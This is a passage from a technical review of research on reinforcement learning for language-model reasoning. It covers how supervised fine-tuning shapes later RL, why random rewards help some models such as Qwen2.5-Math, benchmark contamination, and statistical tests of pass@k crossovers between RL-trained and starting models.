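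Training converges on one format more strongly than the KL formula predicts, since at the optimum correct answers in different formats would keep their relative probabilities. This is plausibly because the first few tokens of an answer determine its format. If one format gets slightly more reward on average, its opening tokens become more likely, the model samples it more often, and the advantage compounds. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some ordinary-language answers and lowered pass@1 only slightly, if at all. Removing the penalty gave much the same result as a coefficient of 0.001. GRPO also converged on one format, but less stably.

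The pretraining mixture also affected how much RL helped. After RL on GSM8K, the researchers tested the larger models on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. The model pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 improved from 33.4% to 43.6%, while the model whose only worked problems came from TinyGSM improved from 4.8% to 9.6%. OpenMathInstruct2 contains problems modelled on the MATH dataset, so the first model had already trained on problems similar to the test before RL began.

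### Habits of checking and backtracking

Two models with similar initial scores can respond very differently to RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at the game before training. After 250 steps of the same PPO procedure, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

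The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before RL. This was only a correlation, and the two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers next tried to give Llama the habits.

Researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Countdown examples that displayed chosen reasoning habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them before RL. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen. In control runs, they fine-tuned Llama on examples with empty reasoning or with placeholder text as long as the real examples. Llama's score then stayed at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't help.

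SFT examples with wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones, provided they showed the habits. This suggests that SFT helps by teaching a way of searching, not only by supplying correct solutions for RL to reinforce. A model that tries several combinations and checks each one will sometimes find the answer, and RL can then reinforce the search. Such a model probably also has a higher success rate before RL starts, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the habits from the effect of that success rate.

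Gandhi and colleagues also tried continued pretraining on mathematical web documents instead of Countdown examples. They selected one set of documents rich in the four habits and another poor in them, then used another model to rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer form. After training on 8.3 million tokens of the rich set, Llama matched Qwen under RL. Training on the poor set gave limited improvement. This makes it less likely that the earlier result came from practice at Countdown.

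Trial and error helps more on Countdown than on most tasks, however. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of times each SFT example went wrong and backtracked, then ran RL on three kinds of puzzle. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, final accuracy was 38.9% with no backtracks, 69.7% with one and 32.4% with three. On Arc-1D, an easier task about transforming rows of numbers, no backtracking was best, at 90.1%. On Sudoku, accuracy was 14.4% with no backtracks, 28.9% with five, and 0% with either one or ten. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 20.8% with one backtrack and 28.0% with ten, so the zeros probably reflect unstable training.

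RL without SFT failed on Sudoku. The reward stayed at 0.1, the score for a correctly formatted wrong answer. The synthetic SFT examples came from a solver and ended in correct solutions, so on this task SFT taught the model a habit and also showed it answers it had never found.

Cai and colleagues also compared SFT on correct attempts by RL-trained models with SFT on incorrect ones. Both had similar effects on later RL in all but one of the tasks where a comparison was possible. When the researchers shuffled the examples so that each question came with the reasoning for a different one, RL barely improved the model. Incorrect reasoning about a question therefore seems much less harmful than reasoning about a different question.

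Once a starting model reasons well, the source of its fine-tuning examples may matter little. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes three versions of a small Qwen model, each fine-tuned on answers from a different frontier model and then trained with the same RL. All three ended up performing comparably. But the frontier models were all strong reasoners, so their answers probably shared the habits that Gandhi and colleagues had to add to Llama.

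### RL with and without supervised fine-tuning first

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked how much pretraining a model needs before RL works. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies (checkpoints) along the way. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO alone, SFT on one worked solution per problem, or SFT followed by GRPO.

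After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, direct RL did about as well as SFT followed by RL, even though the model trained on no worked solutions after pretraining. SFT lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct RL left them almost unchanged.

According to a blog post about an earlier version of *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers ran early checkpoints with four random seeds and reported the best result. In one poor run at 4 billion tokens, pass@1 hardly rose and pass@32 fell, although the training reward looked nearly the same as in a successful run. So RL can work that early, but not reliably. The problem disappeared by about 10 billion tokens.

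Direct RL also did less well on harder problems. The blog post reports gains of 5% to 10% on the competition-level MATH benchmark, never enough to match SFT. When Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining, the gains from RL became much larger, and direct RL matched SFT. Using a 4-billion-parameter model with the original data raised the starting scores but didn't increase the gains. In a separate GSM8K test, sampling 64 answers per problem instead of 5 led to similar final scores, even on problems that were hard for the starting model.

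The most disputed result concerns sharpening. RL without prior SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. In the usual order, SFT raised pass@32 substantially, and RL then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT has already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL only refines what it knows. Without SFT, they argue, the model has to discover solutions for itself.

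From 10 billion tokens onward, direct RL and SFT followed by RL reached about the same pass@32, so the two routes differ mainly in which stage produces the gain. RL has less room to improve pass@32 when SFT has already raised it.

A higher pass@32 is also weak evidence that a model can solve new problems. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%, pass@32 rises from 28% to 97%, even though the starting model could already solve the problem. Ruling out sharpening would take far more than 32 samples per problem. Differences in prompting further complicate the comparison, because the starting models had eight worked examples in the prompt and the trained models had none.

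### Exposure to solutions or loss of variety?

*Echo Chamber* provides a partial test of Bansal and colleagues' explanation. Zhao and colleagues applied RL with no separate SFT stage, and pass@64 on GSM8K still failed to improve or fell slightly, so sharpening doesn't require a separate SFT stage. But their pretraining data included millions of worked solutions to problems derived from the GSM8K training questions, the same questions they used for RL. If exposure during pretraining counts, the explanation still holds, but it must then depend on the amount of exposure, because 20% of Bansal and colleagues' own pretraining data was mathematics.

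Other evidence suggests that SFT limits later RL by making a model's answers less varied. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes, then applied the same RL. Before RL, the 32-pass model scored slightly higher, averaging 10.0% across eight benchmarks against 9.1% for the 2-pass model. After RL, it scored lower, averaging 14.9% against 17.0%.

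Both models were trained on the same solutions, so exposure to them alone can't explain the difference. The model with 32 passes spread its probability over next tokens far less widely, with an average entropy (a measure of that spread) of 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the other model. Liu and colleagues then averaged its weights with those of the model before SFT and reset a small set of neurons to their earlier values. This cut its starting score to 5.4%, the lowest of any model, but RL raised it to 17.5%, the highest final score. Thirty-two passes is a deliberately extreme amount of SFT, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary training.

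Milder changes to SFT support the same conclusion. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, encouraged variety during SFT and reported average scores after RL that were 2.06 points higher for a Llama model and 1.20 points higher for a Qwen model. In *PriFT* (2026), one variant of SFT produced a stronger model than ordinary SFT, but that model gained less from the same RL. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025), RL brought an ordinary and a more varied starting model to the same pass@1, but the varied one had a higher pass@k from k = 2 upward. Each of these papers promotes its own version of SFT, so the exact gains may be overstated.

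Variety may also explain why more worked solutions can help. When Bansal and colleagues ran SFT on all of the roughly 23 solutions available per problem, instead of one, SFT alone beat both direct RL and SFT followed by RL on pass@8 and pass@32. Adding RL after this SFT still gave the highest pass@1. The researchers also tried averaging an RL update and a one-solution SFT update at every step. At every checkpoint, this gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than either direct RL or SFT.

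## Why do random rewards improve some models and damage others?

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any lasting improvement must come from the starting model, the prompts or the update rule. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported large improvements with random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO on the DeepScaleR collection of mathematics problems and varied the rule for which answers earned a reward of 1. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 after 300 steps, from a starting accuracy of 49.4%.

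| Answers that earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues call the random and wrong-answer rewards spurious. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards in the table. OLMo2-7B, from another developer, clearly improved only when correct answers earned the reward. Llama models mostly stayed about the same or got worse under spurious rewards.

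The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the models did, every reward that didn't use correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Part of the MATH-500 gain reflects a low starting score. When Shao and colleagues put a passage of Latin placeholder text in the prompt, the model scored 68.8% without RL training, almost as high as it did after training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, whose critique of scores reported in RL papers includes *Spurious Rewards*, argue that RL should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

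### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues first looked for a useful behavior that RL might have made more frequent. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 90% or more. Averaged over the rewards, problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement.

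The model might write code mainly for problems it finds easy, so these figures don't prove that code helps. To test this, the researchers forced every answer to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy also fell, from 41.6% to 22.2%, although it already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers. It was more accurate without code, and most of its gain under RL came from abandoning code.

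The habit of writing code doesn't explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing code, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They also found that rewarding answers that avoided heavy repetition improved the model. Writing code was probably one of several good habits that the model used less often than it could have.

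### Clipping in the update rule

Random rewards have no obvious way to favour any habit. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a random reward gives every answer an expected advantage of zero. Even if most rewarded answers are correct, most penalised answers will be correct too, so the rewards don't favour correct answers on average.

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping could, over many updates, favour tokens the model already prefers. In their runs, GRPO made eight updates from each batch of answers. Once these updates have raised a token's probability by more than 20%, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases. A token that started at 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. For a token that started at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks its increases. Shao and colleagues made this their main explanation when they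 revised the paper in February 2026.

The original test of the clipping explanation partly supports it. Random rewards raised accuracy fairly consistently with clipping and produced no average gain without it, though some unclipped runs still reached high accuracy. Two of the three methods used to avoid clipping also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, so training had less opportunity to change the model in those runs.

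Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with similar settings and found nearly the opposite. Unclipped runs often improved and clipped runs sometimes declined, which makes it unlikely that clipping is necessary for random rewards to improve a model. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the ordinary part averages to zero under random rewards, while a small correction in a constant direction can add up.

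Even when the expected update is zero, a model can change a lot over a single run. Each random update changes the model slightly, and the changed model then produces the next batch of answers. Some runs could drift towards a better habit and others towards a worse one, which would explain why results vary so much between repetitions.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

Random rewards may improve Qwen's scores because the model was already trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.6% of the time, and its continuation contained the correct answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's exact completion rate fell to zero on a set of problems released in May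 2025. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data.

To test whether this contamination caused the gains, the researchers generated new arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on another 300. Correct answers often have many decimal places, so they used a reward that gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward the model improved steadily, and its average score eventually passed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave little or no lasting gain.

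Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from contamination rather than mathematical strength. Their experiment can't fully separate the two, because long chains of arithmetic differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new. The model may also have already been using its best method for the arithmetic. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which memorised answers can't explain. But it stopped writing code when they retold the problems with a different story, so familiarity with the wording probably mattered.

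### Strength on the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, looked for tasks that a model was good at but hadn't seen. They measured ability by pass@k and checked for contamination by asking models to complete truncated problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were both good at the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems designed to depend little on prior knowledge, and neither completed any of the truncated problems from that part.

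The table shows accuracy before RL, after RL with correct rewards, and after RL with random rewards. SynLogic and BBH are also collections of reasoning problems. The researchers classed Qwen as strong on MATH-500 and Operation, and Llama as strong only on Operation.

| Model and test | Before RL | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% |
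| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% |
| Qwen, BBH | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama, BBH | 38.6% | 49.1% | 32.1% |

Both models improved on Operation when trained with random rewards, so random rewards can help even without contamination. Learning the answer format explains only part of Qwen's gain on Operation, because rewarding format alone raised its score to just 37.2%.

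The division into strong and weak tasks predicts the effect of random rewards less reliably than the paper suggests. Qwen gained 8.7 points on SynLogic from random rewards, although it was weak on that task, and lost 12.5 points on BBH, where its accuracy before RL was higher than on Operation. We therefore can't use pass@1 to predict which tasks will benefit, and pass@k gives only a rough prediction.

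Training on a single problem shows the same pattern. Earlier work had reported that it could nearly match training on a whole dataset. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that training on one randomly chosen problem with correct rewards raised Qwen from 40.8% to 58.7% on MATH-500. Random rewards on the full dataset gave almost the same score, 57.5%, so much of the benefit may have little to do with what the model learns from the problem. One problem chosen by a selection algorithm gave 65.2%. Llama didn't gain on MATH-500 from either choice of problem, and on SynLogic a single random problem left both models at 0.8%.

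In a separate test, the researchers trained each model on a single logic puzzle, either a harder one that it solved in 1 of 16 attempts or an easier one that it solved in 5 of 16 (3 of 16 for Llama). Accuracy rose on that puzzle and on others of the same type, but not on other types.

The effect of training only on wrong answers also depended on the task. Penalising Qwen's wrong answers, with no reward for correct ones, brought it to 68.7% on MATH-500, close to the 71.0% from full RL. On SynLogic the same method gave no gain, while learning only from correct answers raised accuracy from 1.5% to 24.8%. Making wrong answers less probable helps if correct answers become more probable as a result, which is less likely when the model rarely produces correct answers.

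Chen, Li and colleagues also found that stronger models benefited more from random rewards. A Llama model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although that run, which did not use clipping, later collapsed. They argue that random rewards misdirect less of the signal when more answers are correct. For a group with c correct answers out of G, they calculate an expected loss of advantage of c(G − c)/G. But this equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would have given those answers. Random rewards therefore remove all of the signal on average, however strong the model is, and the formula does not explain the gains.

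### Narrow and broad sets of prompts

Clay and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also tested how the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. They drew each reward at random between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on 100 mathematics problems, as in Shao and colleagues' work. When trained on 10,000 prompts from general chatbot conversations, it barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

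Random rewards damaged OLMo 3. The researchers started from a version that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and 400 training steps on 100 mathematics prompts cut its GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%. Its scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by only two or three points. When the researchers trained it on 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, code and instructions, all three scores collapsed.

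Clay and colleagues argue that training on a narrow set of prompts makes a model put more probability on the answers it already gives most often, which helps if those answers are good. This fits the fall in OLMo 3's entropy during narrow training, but it doesn't explain the damage, because OLMo 3's most common answers were usually correct. It scored 86% on GSM8K, and its most common answers there were correct more often than Qwen's were on MATH-500. A more likely explanation is that OLMo 3 was already using its best methods, so random changes would mostly make it worse. Qwen had a better method that it used inconsistently.

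The narrow and broad prompt sets also differ in several ways. The narrow sets had a hundredth as many prompts, so training repeated each one far more often. Shao and colleagues got their gains from the whole DeepScaleR collection, which suggests that the subject of the prompts matters more than their number.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the role of the prompt by training a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on arithmetic prompts whose questions they had replaced with random tokens. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real arithmetic problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every evaluation when they removed the instruction too. The instruction was apparently enough to make the model produce mathematical reasoning that random updates could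 strengthen.

### The same answers and rewards, two different models

In all the experiments described so far, a better starting model also produced better answers to train on. Mao and colleagues removed this difference by training two versions of OLMo 2 on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining, and the other had another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully selected data. They ran each combination 16 times and tested the models on newly generated arithmetic problems.

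| Source of the answers | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretrained | Mid-trained | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-trained | Pretrained | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-trained model gained more from both sets of answers, so their quality can't be the only cause. The test problems were new, which is also evidence against contamination as a full explanation. Mao and colleagues propose using a model's response to random rewards as a measure of what further training could bring out of it.

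The best results were rare, however. In the second row, the run that reached 80% accounts for nearly all of the average gain, and the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. A researcher who ran that experiment once would probably have concluded that random rewards had no effect.

### Controls for RL experiments

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including a run with spurious rewards as a control. This control should use the same problems, prompts and number of steps as the main run. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points on MATH-500, which is a better estimate of what the correct answers contributed than the full gain of 29.1 points. Several repetitions are necessary because single runs vary so much. The starting model should also get a good prompt, or the gain attributed to RL will include the effect of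 fixing a bad one.

Researchers should test a new method on at least two model families. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math are not enough, because they share pretraining data and many behaviors.

The test problems need to be newer than the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause of the random-reward gains as unsettled, but reports agreement that older benchmarks can make any reward look useful. The 2025 AIME was a suitable test for Qwen2.5 but may not be for models released since. Newly generated problems avoid this issue, but they are a useful test only if correct rewards can improve the model on them. Otherwise, a lack of improvement under random rewards shows only that the problems were too hard.

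## Do released RL-trained models solve more problems than their starting models?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL lets models solve new problems or only solve the same ones more often. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. The crossover is the number of attempts at which the starting models catch up.

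The comparison covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of the mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. Their starting models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all of which had only been pretrained. Yue and colleagues always gave the starting model and the RL-trained model the same prompt, without worked examples. They usually sampled 128 answers per problem, but 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems, and limited each answer to 16,384 tokens.

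On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, RL-trained models known for high AIME scores, beat their starting models by up to about 30 points on the 2024 AIME at k = 1 but fell behind them as k increased.

The RL-trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models missed. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) reports that the RL-trained model alone solved 0–1% of the problems on the 2024 AIME and MATH-500. For one 7-billion-parameter pair, Yue and colleagues list every AIME problem each model solved. Both models solved 19 of the 30, the starting model alone solved four, and the RL-trained model alone solved none. For a different pair, tested on a range of 51 programming problems, both models solved 19, the starting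 model alone solved four, and the RL-trained model alone solved one.

These lists are better evidence that RL added few solvable problems than that it removed any. On the AIME, the starting model solved four problems that the RL-trained model didn't, and the reverse never happened. If neither model had an advantage, all four would favor the starting model by chance one time in 16.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods produce no fundamentally new reasoning, and that the starting model sets an upper limit on what the trained model can do. They also found that the starting model gave fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. Unlike the RL-trained models, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (given SFT on that stronger model's answers) scored higher than its starting model at every k. These tests could therefore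 detect an improvement at large k.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. The table shows GRPO's results on 821 competition problems held out of training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. On MATH-500, however, the models trained with six different RL algorithms all had a slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. These differences are one to six problems out of 500, so they could be chance, but they don't fit the claim that starting models overtake RL-trained ones on every benchmark.

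### Lucky answers and longer training

A model can reach a correct final answer through invalid reasoning, and pass@k counts this as a success. The problem grows with k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64%. Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore propose CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), which counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the final answer are right. They argue that RL improves reasoning by this measure, and that the crossover comes partly from using pass@k.

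Yue and colleagues checked whether the starting model's correct answers came from guessing. They removed AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and the starting model still overtook the RL-trained one. They also read the successful answers to grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the starting model had one for five of six and the RL-trained model for four of six.

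Lucky answers were no more common for the starting model than for the RL-trained model in this sample, though the AIME part is tiny. The programming results are harder to attribute to luck, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

Another reply is that the models had not trained for long enough. Liu, Diao and colleagues, in *ProRL* (2025), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on problems that included mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They report that the trained model solved problems its starting model could not, especially in areas where the starting model was weak. In Yue and colleagues' own run, pass@256 fell as training went on, which is evidence against this reply, but that run was shorter and used only 2,000 mathematics problems.

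### When is a crossover more than chance?

Both sides of this debate accepted that the curves cross. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asks whether the data are strong enough to show it.

Separate error bars at each k can't show whether there is a crossover, because a crossover requires at least two points, one where the RL-trained model leads and a later one where it trails. Neighbouring points also come from the same sampled answers, so an unlucky set of problems can push the estimated difference between the models below zero over a whole range of k.

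Chen Yang's test subtracts the starting model's pass@k from the RL-trained model's on each problem, then averages the resulting difference curves. To estimate how much this average curve could vary by chance, the test multiplies each problem's deviation from it by a random number and averages the results, repeating this 4,000 times. Within each repetition, a problem keeps the same random number at every k, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring points. The test then draws a band around the average curve that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. The data support a crossover only if the entire band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

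Chen Yang applied the test to nine public RL-trained models at ordinary token limits of 3,000 to 16,000. The test problems were 500 from MATH-500 and 500 from the training set of DeepScaleR, one of the nine models. The average curves of six models dropped below zero, but only the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model met the criterion. Its band fell below zero from k = 114 onward, by less than a tenth of a point. Testing many models raises the chance that at least one will pass by luck, and after a standard correction for this, no model met the criterion.

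The test can fail even when there is a real crossover. Chen Yang estimated that, with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem, it would detect a crossover of the size the data suggested only 14% of the time for the ProRL model and 52% of the time for DeepScaleR. All four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used also fell behind their starting models on average, at values of k between 25 and 74. That agreement is more suggestive than any single result, although the four comparisons are not independent because they used the same problems. The published crossovers at these token limits are plausible but unproven.

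### The token limit can change the result

A response that reaches the token limit before giving a final answer counts as wrong. Starting models often write longer responses than their RL-trained versions, so a low limit lowers their scores more. Chen Yang measured this effect by testing the 1.5-billion-parameter model DeepScaleR and its starting model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits. The starting model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

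| Token limit | Answers cut off, starting model | Answers cut off, DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k tested | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | Visible at k = 27, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | Visible at k = 15, supported |

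With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR appeared at least as good as its starting model at every k, but at 32,000 tokens their pass@k curves crossed, and the crossover was statistically supported. The higher limit also removed more than half of DeepScaleR's lead in pass@1, because the starting model had room to finish its answers.

A low token limit can also put the RL-trained model at a disadvantage. On programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and the ProRL model both had a higher pass@1 than their starting model and no clear loss at larger k. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, about half of the starting model's answers reached the limit, compared with 61% to 82% of the RL-trained models' answers. At this lower limit, both RL-trained models scored significantly below the starting model at every k up to 64.

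Qwen2.5-1.5B was the most extreme case, failing to stop before the length limit in 78% of its answers. The SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from it scored 26 points higher at k = 1 and 38 points higher at k = 128. Much of that lead may come from learning to end an answer. Truncation can't explain the crossovers in the three larger Qwen2.5 pairs from SimpleRL-Zoo, where the limit cut off less than 2% of the answers from either model.

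### New problems and a higher limit

For a cleaner comparison, Chen Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set and raised the token limit to 32,768. Each model answered every problem 128 times. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported differences and the number of problems that only the starting model solved.

| RL-trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Supported crossover | Solved only by the RL-trained model | Solved only by the starting model |
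|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No | 21 | 22 |

The two 1.5-billion-parameter RL-trained models did lose their lead over the starting model. According to the test, each first fell behind somewhere between about 11 and 63 samples. Truncation can't be the cause, because it still affected the starting model more, cutting off 7.8% of its answers against less than 1% for either RL-trained model. Without truncation, the starting model's lead at large k would probably have been larger.

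There was no good evidence of a loss in either of the two 7-billion-parameter models. AceReason stayed ahead of its starting model at every k up to 128, and Skywork-OR1 finished level with its own, so RL does not always produce a crossover. Model size may not be the reason for the difference, since the models also had different training data and methods. Test problems in the training data could also have hidden a loss. Chen Yang removed problems that were in DeepScaleR's training set, but the 7-billion-parameter models trained on other collections, which may have contained some of the test problems.

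The ProRL result weakens the argument that longer training is enough. The model had trained for thousands of steps on varied tasks, but it solved fewer competition problems than its starting model at k = 128. However, *ProRL* reported the largest gains in areas where the starting model was weak. The starting model already solved 60% of the competition problems on a single attempt, so the test provides little evidence about those areas.

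Each RL-trained model also solved 11 to 22 problems (1% to 2% of the total) that its starting model failed in all 128 attempts. Some of these successes must be luck, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail 128 attempts in a row about 28% of the time. The crossover of the smaller models came from a small group of problems that they stopped solving altogether, while their success rates rose on many problems of similar difficulty.

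### Why more problems help more than more samples

These comparisons are uncertain because each success rate comes from a limited number of samples and because the test contains only some of the problems it could have contained. Taking more samples per problem reduces only the first source of uncertainty, while adding more problems reduces both.

At the largest k, the result depends on the few problems that only one of the two models solved. For DeepScaleR, one model solved 33 problems that the other didn't, and the other solved 12, a difference of 21. The standard error of this difference is roughly the square root of the total number of unshared problems, √45, or about 7. The difference is about three standard errors, which is fairly convincing. With a quarter as many problems and the same proportions, the split would be about 8 to 3, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors.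 Drawing more samples per problem would not make up for having fewer problems.

Chen Yang compared two ways to allocate about a million answers in the DeepScaleR comparison at 16,000 tokens. At a strict threshold, the test would detect a real loss 88% of the time with 4,000 problems and 128 samples per problem from each model, and 49% of the time with 1,000 problems and 512 samples.

Each problem still needs at least as many samples as the largest k of interest. Problems with success rates of one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand will both usually show no correct answers in 256 attempts. But the chance of at least one success in 4,096 attempts is about 98% for the first and 4% for the second, so a curve fitted to 256 samples can't reliably predict results at 4,096.

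To measure performance directly at large k, Chen Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the starting model at around k = 200. At k = 4,096 they still solved 10 to 17 fewer problems, though the uncertainty band for each difference included zero. Only one of the four met the full criterion for a crossover. A model trained instead with SFT on worked solutions solved 24 more problems than the starting model at k = 4,096, and its whole uncertainty band was above zero. The GRPO runs lasted only 100 steps, so these results don't show the effect of prolonged training.

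### Finishing, reliability and reach

Most developers report pass@1, and Shan Yang examines what a gain in that score consists of. Yang compares 20 released RL-trained models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to their starting models, all of which already wrote long chains of reasoning. Each model answered every mathematics and physics problem eight times at several token limits, and Yang divides the change in pass@1 into three parts.

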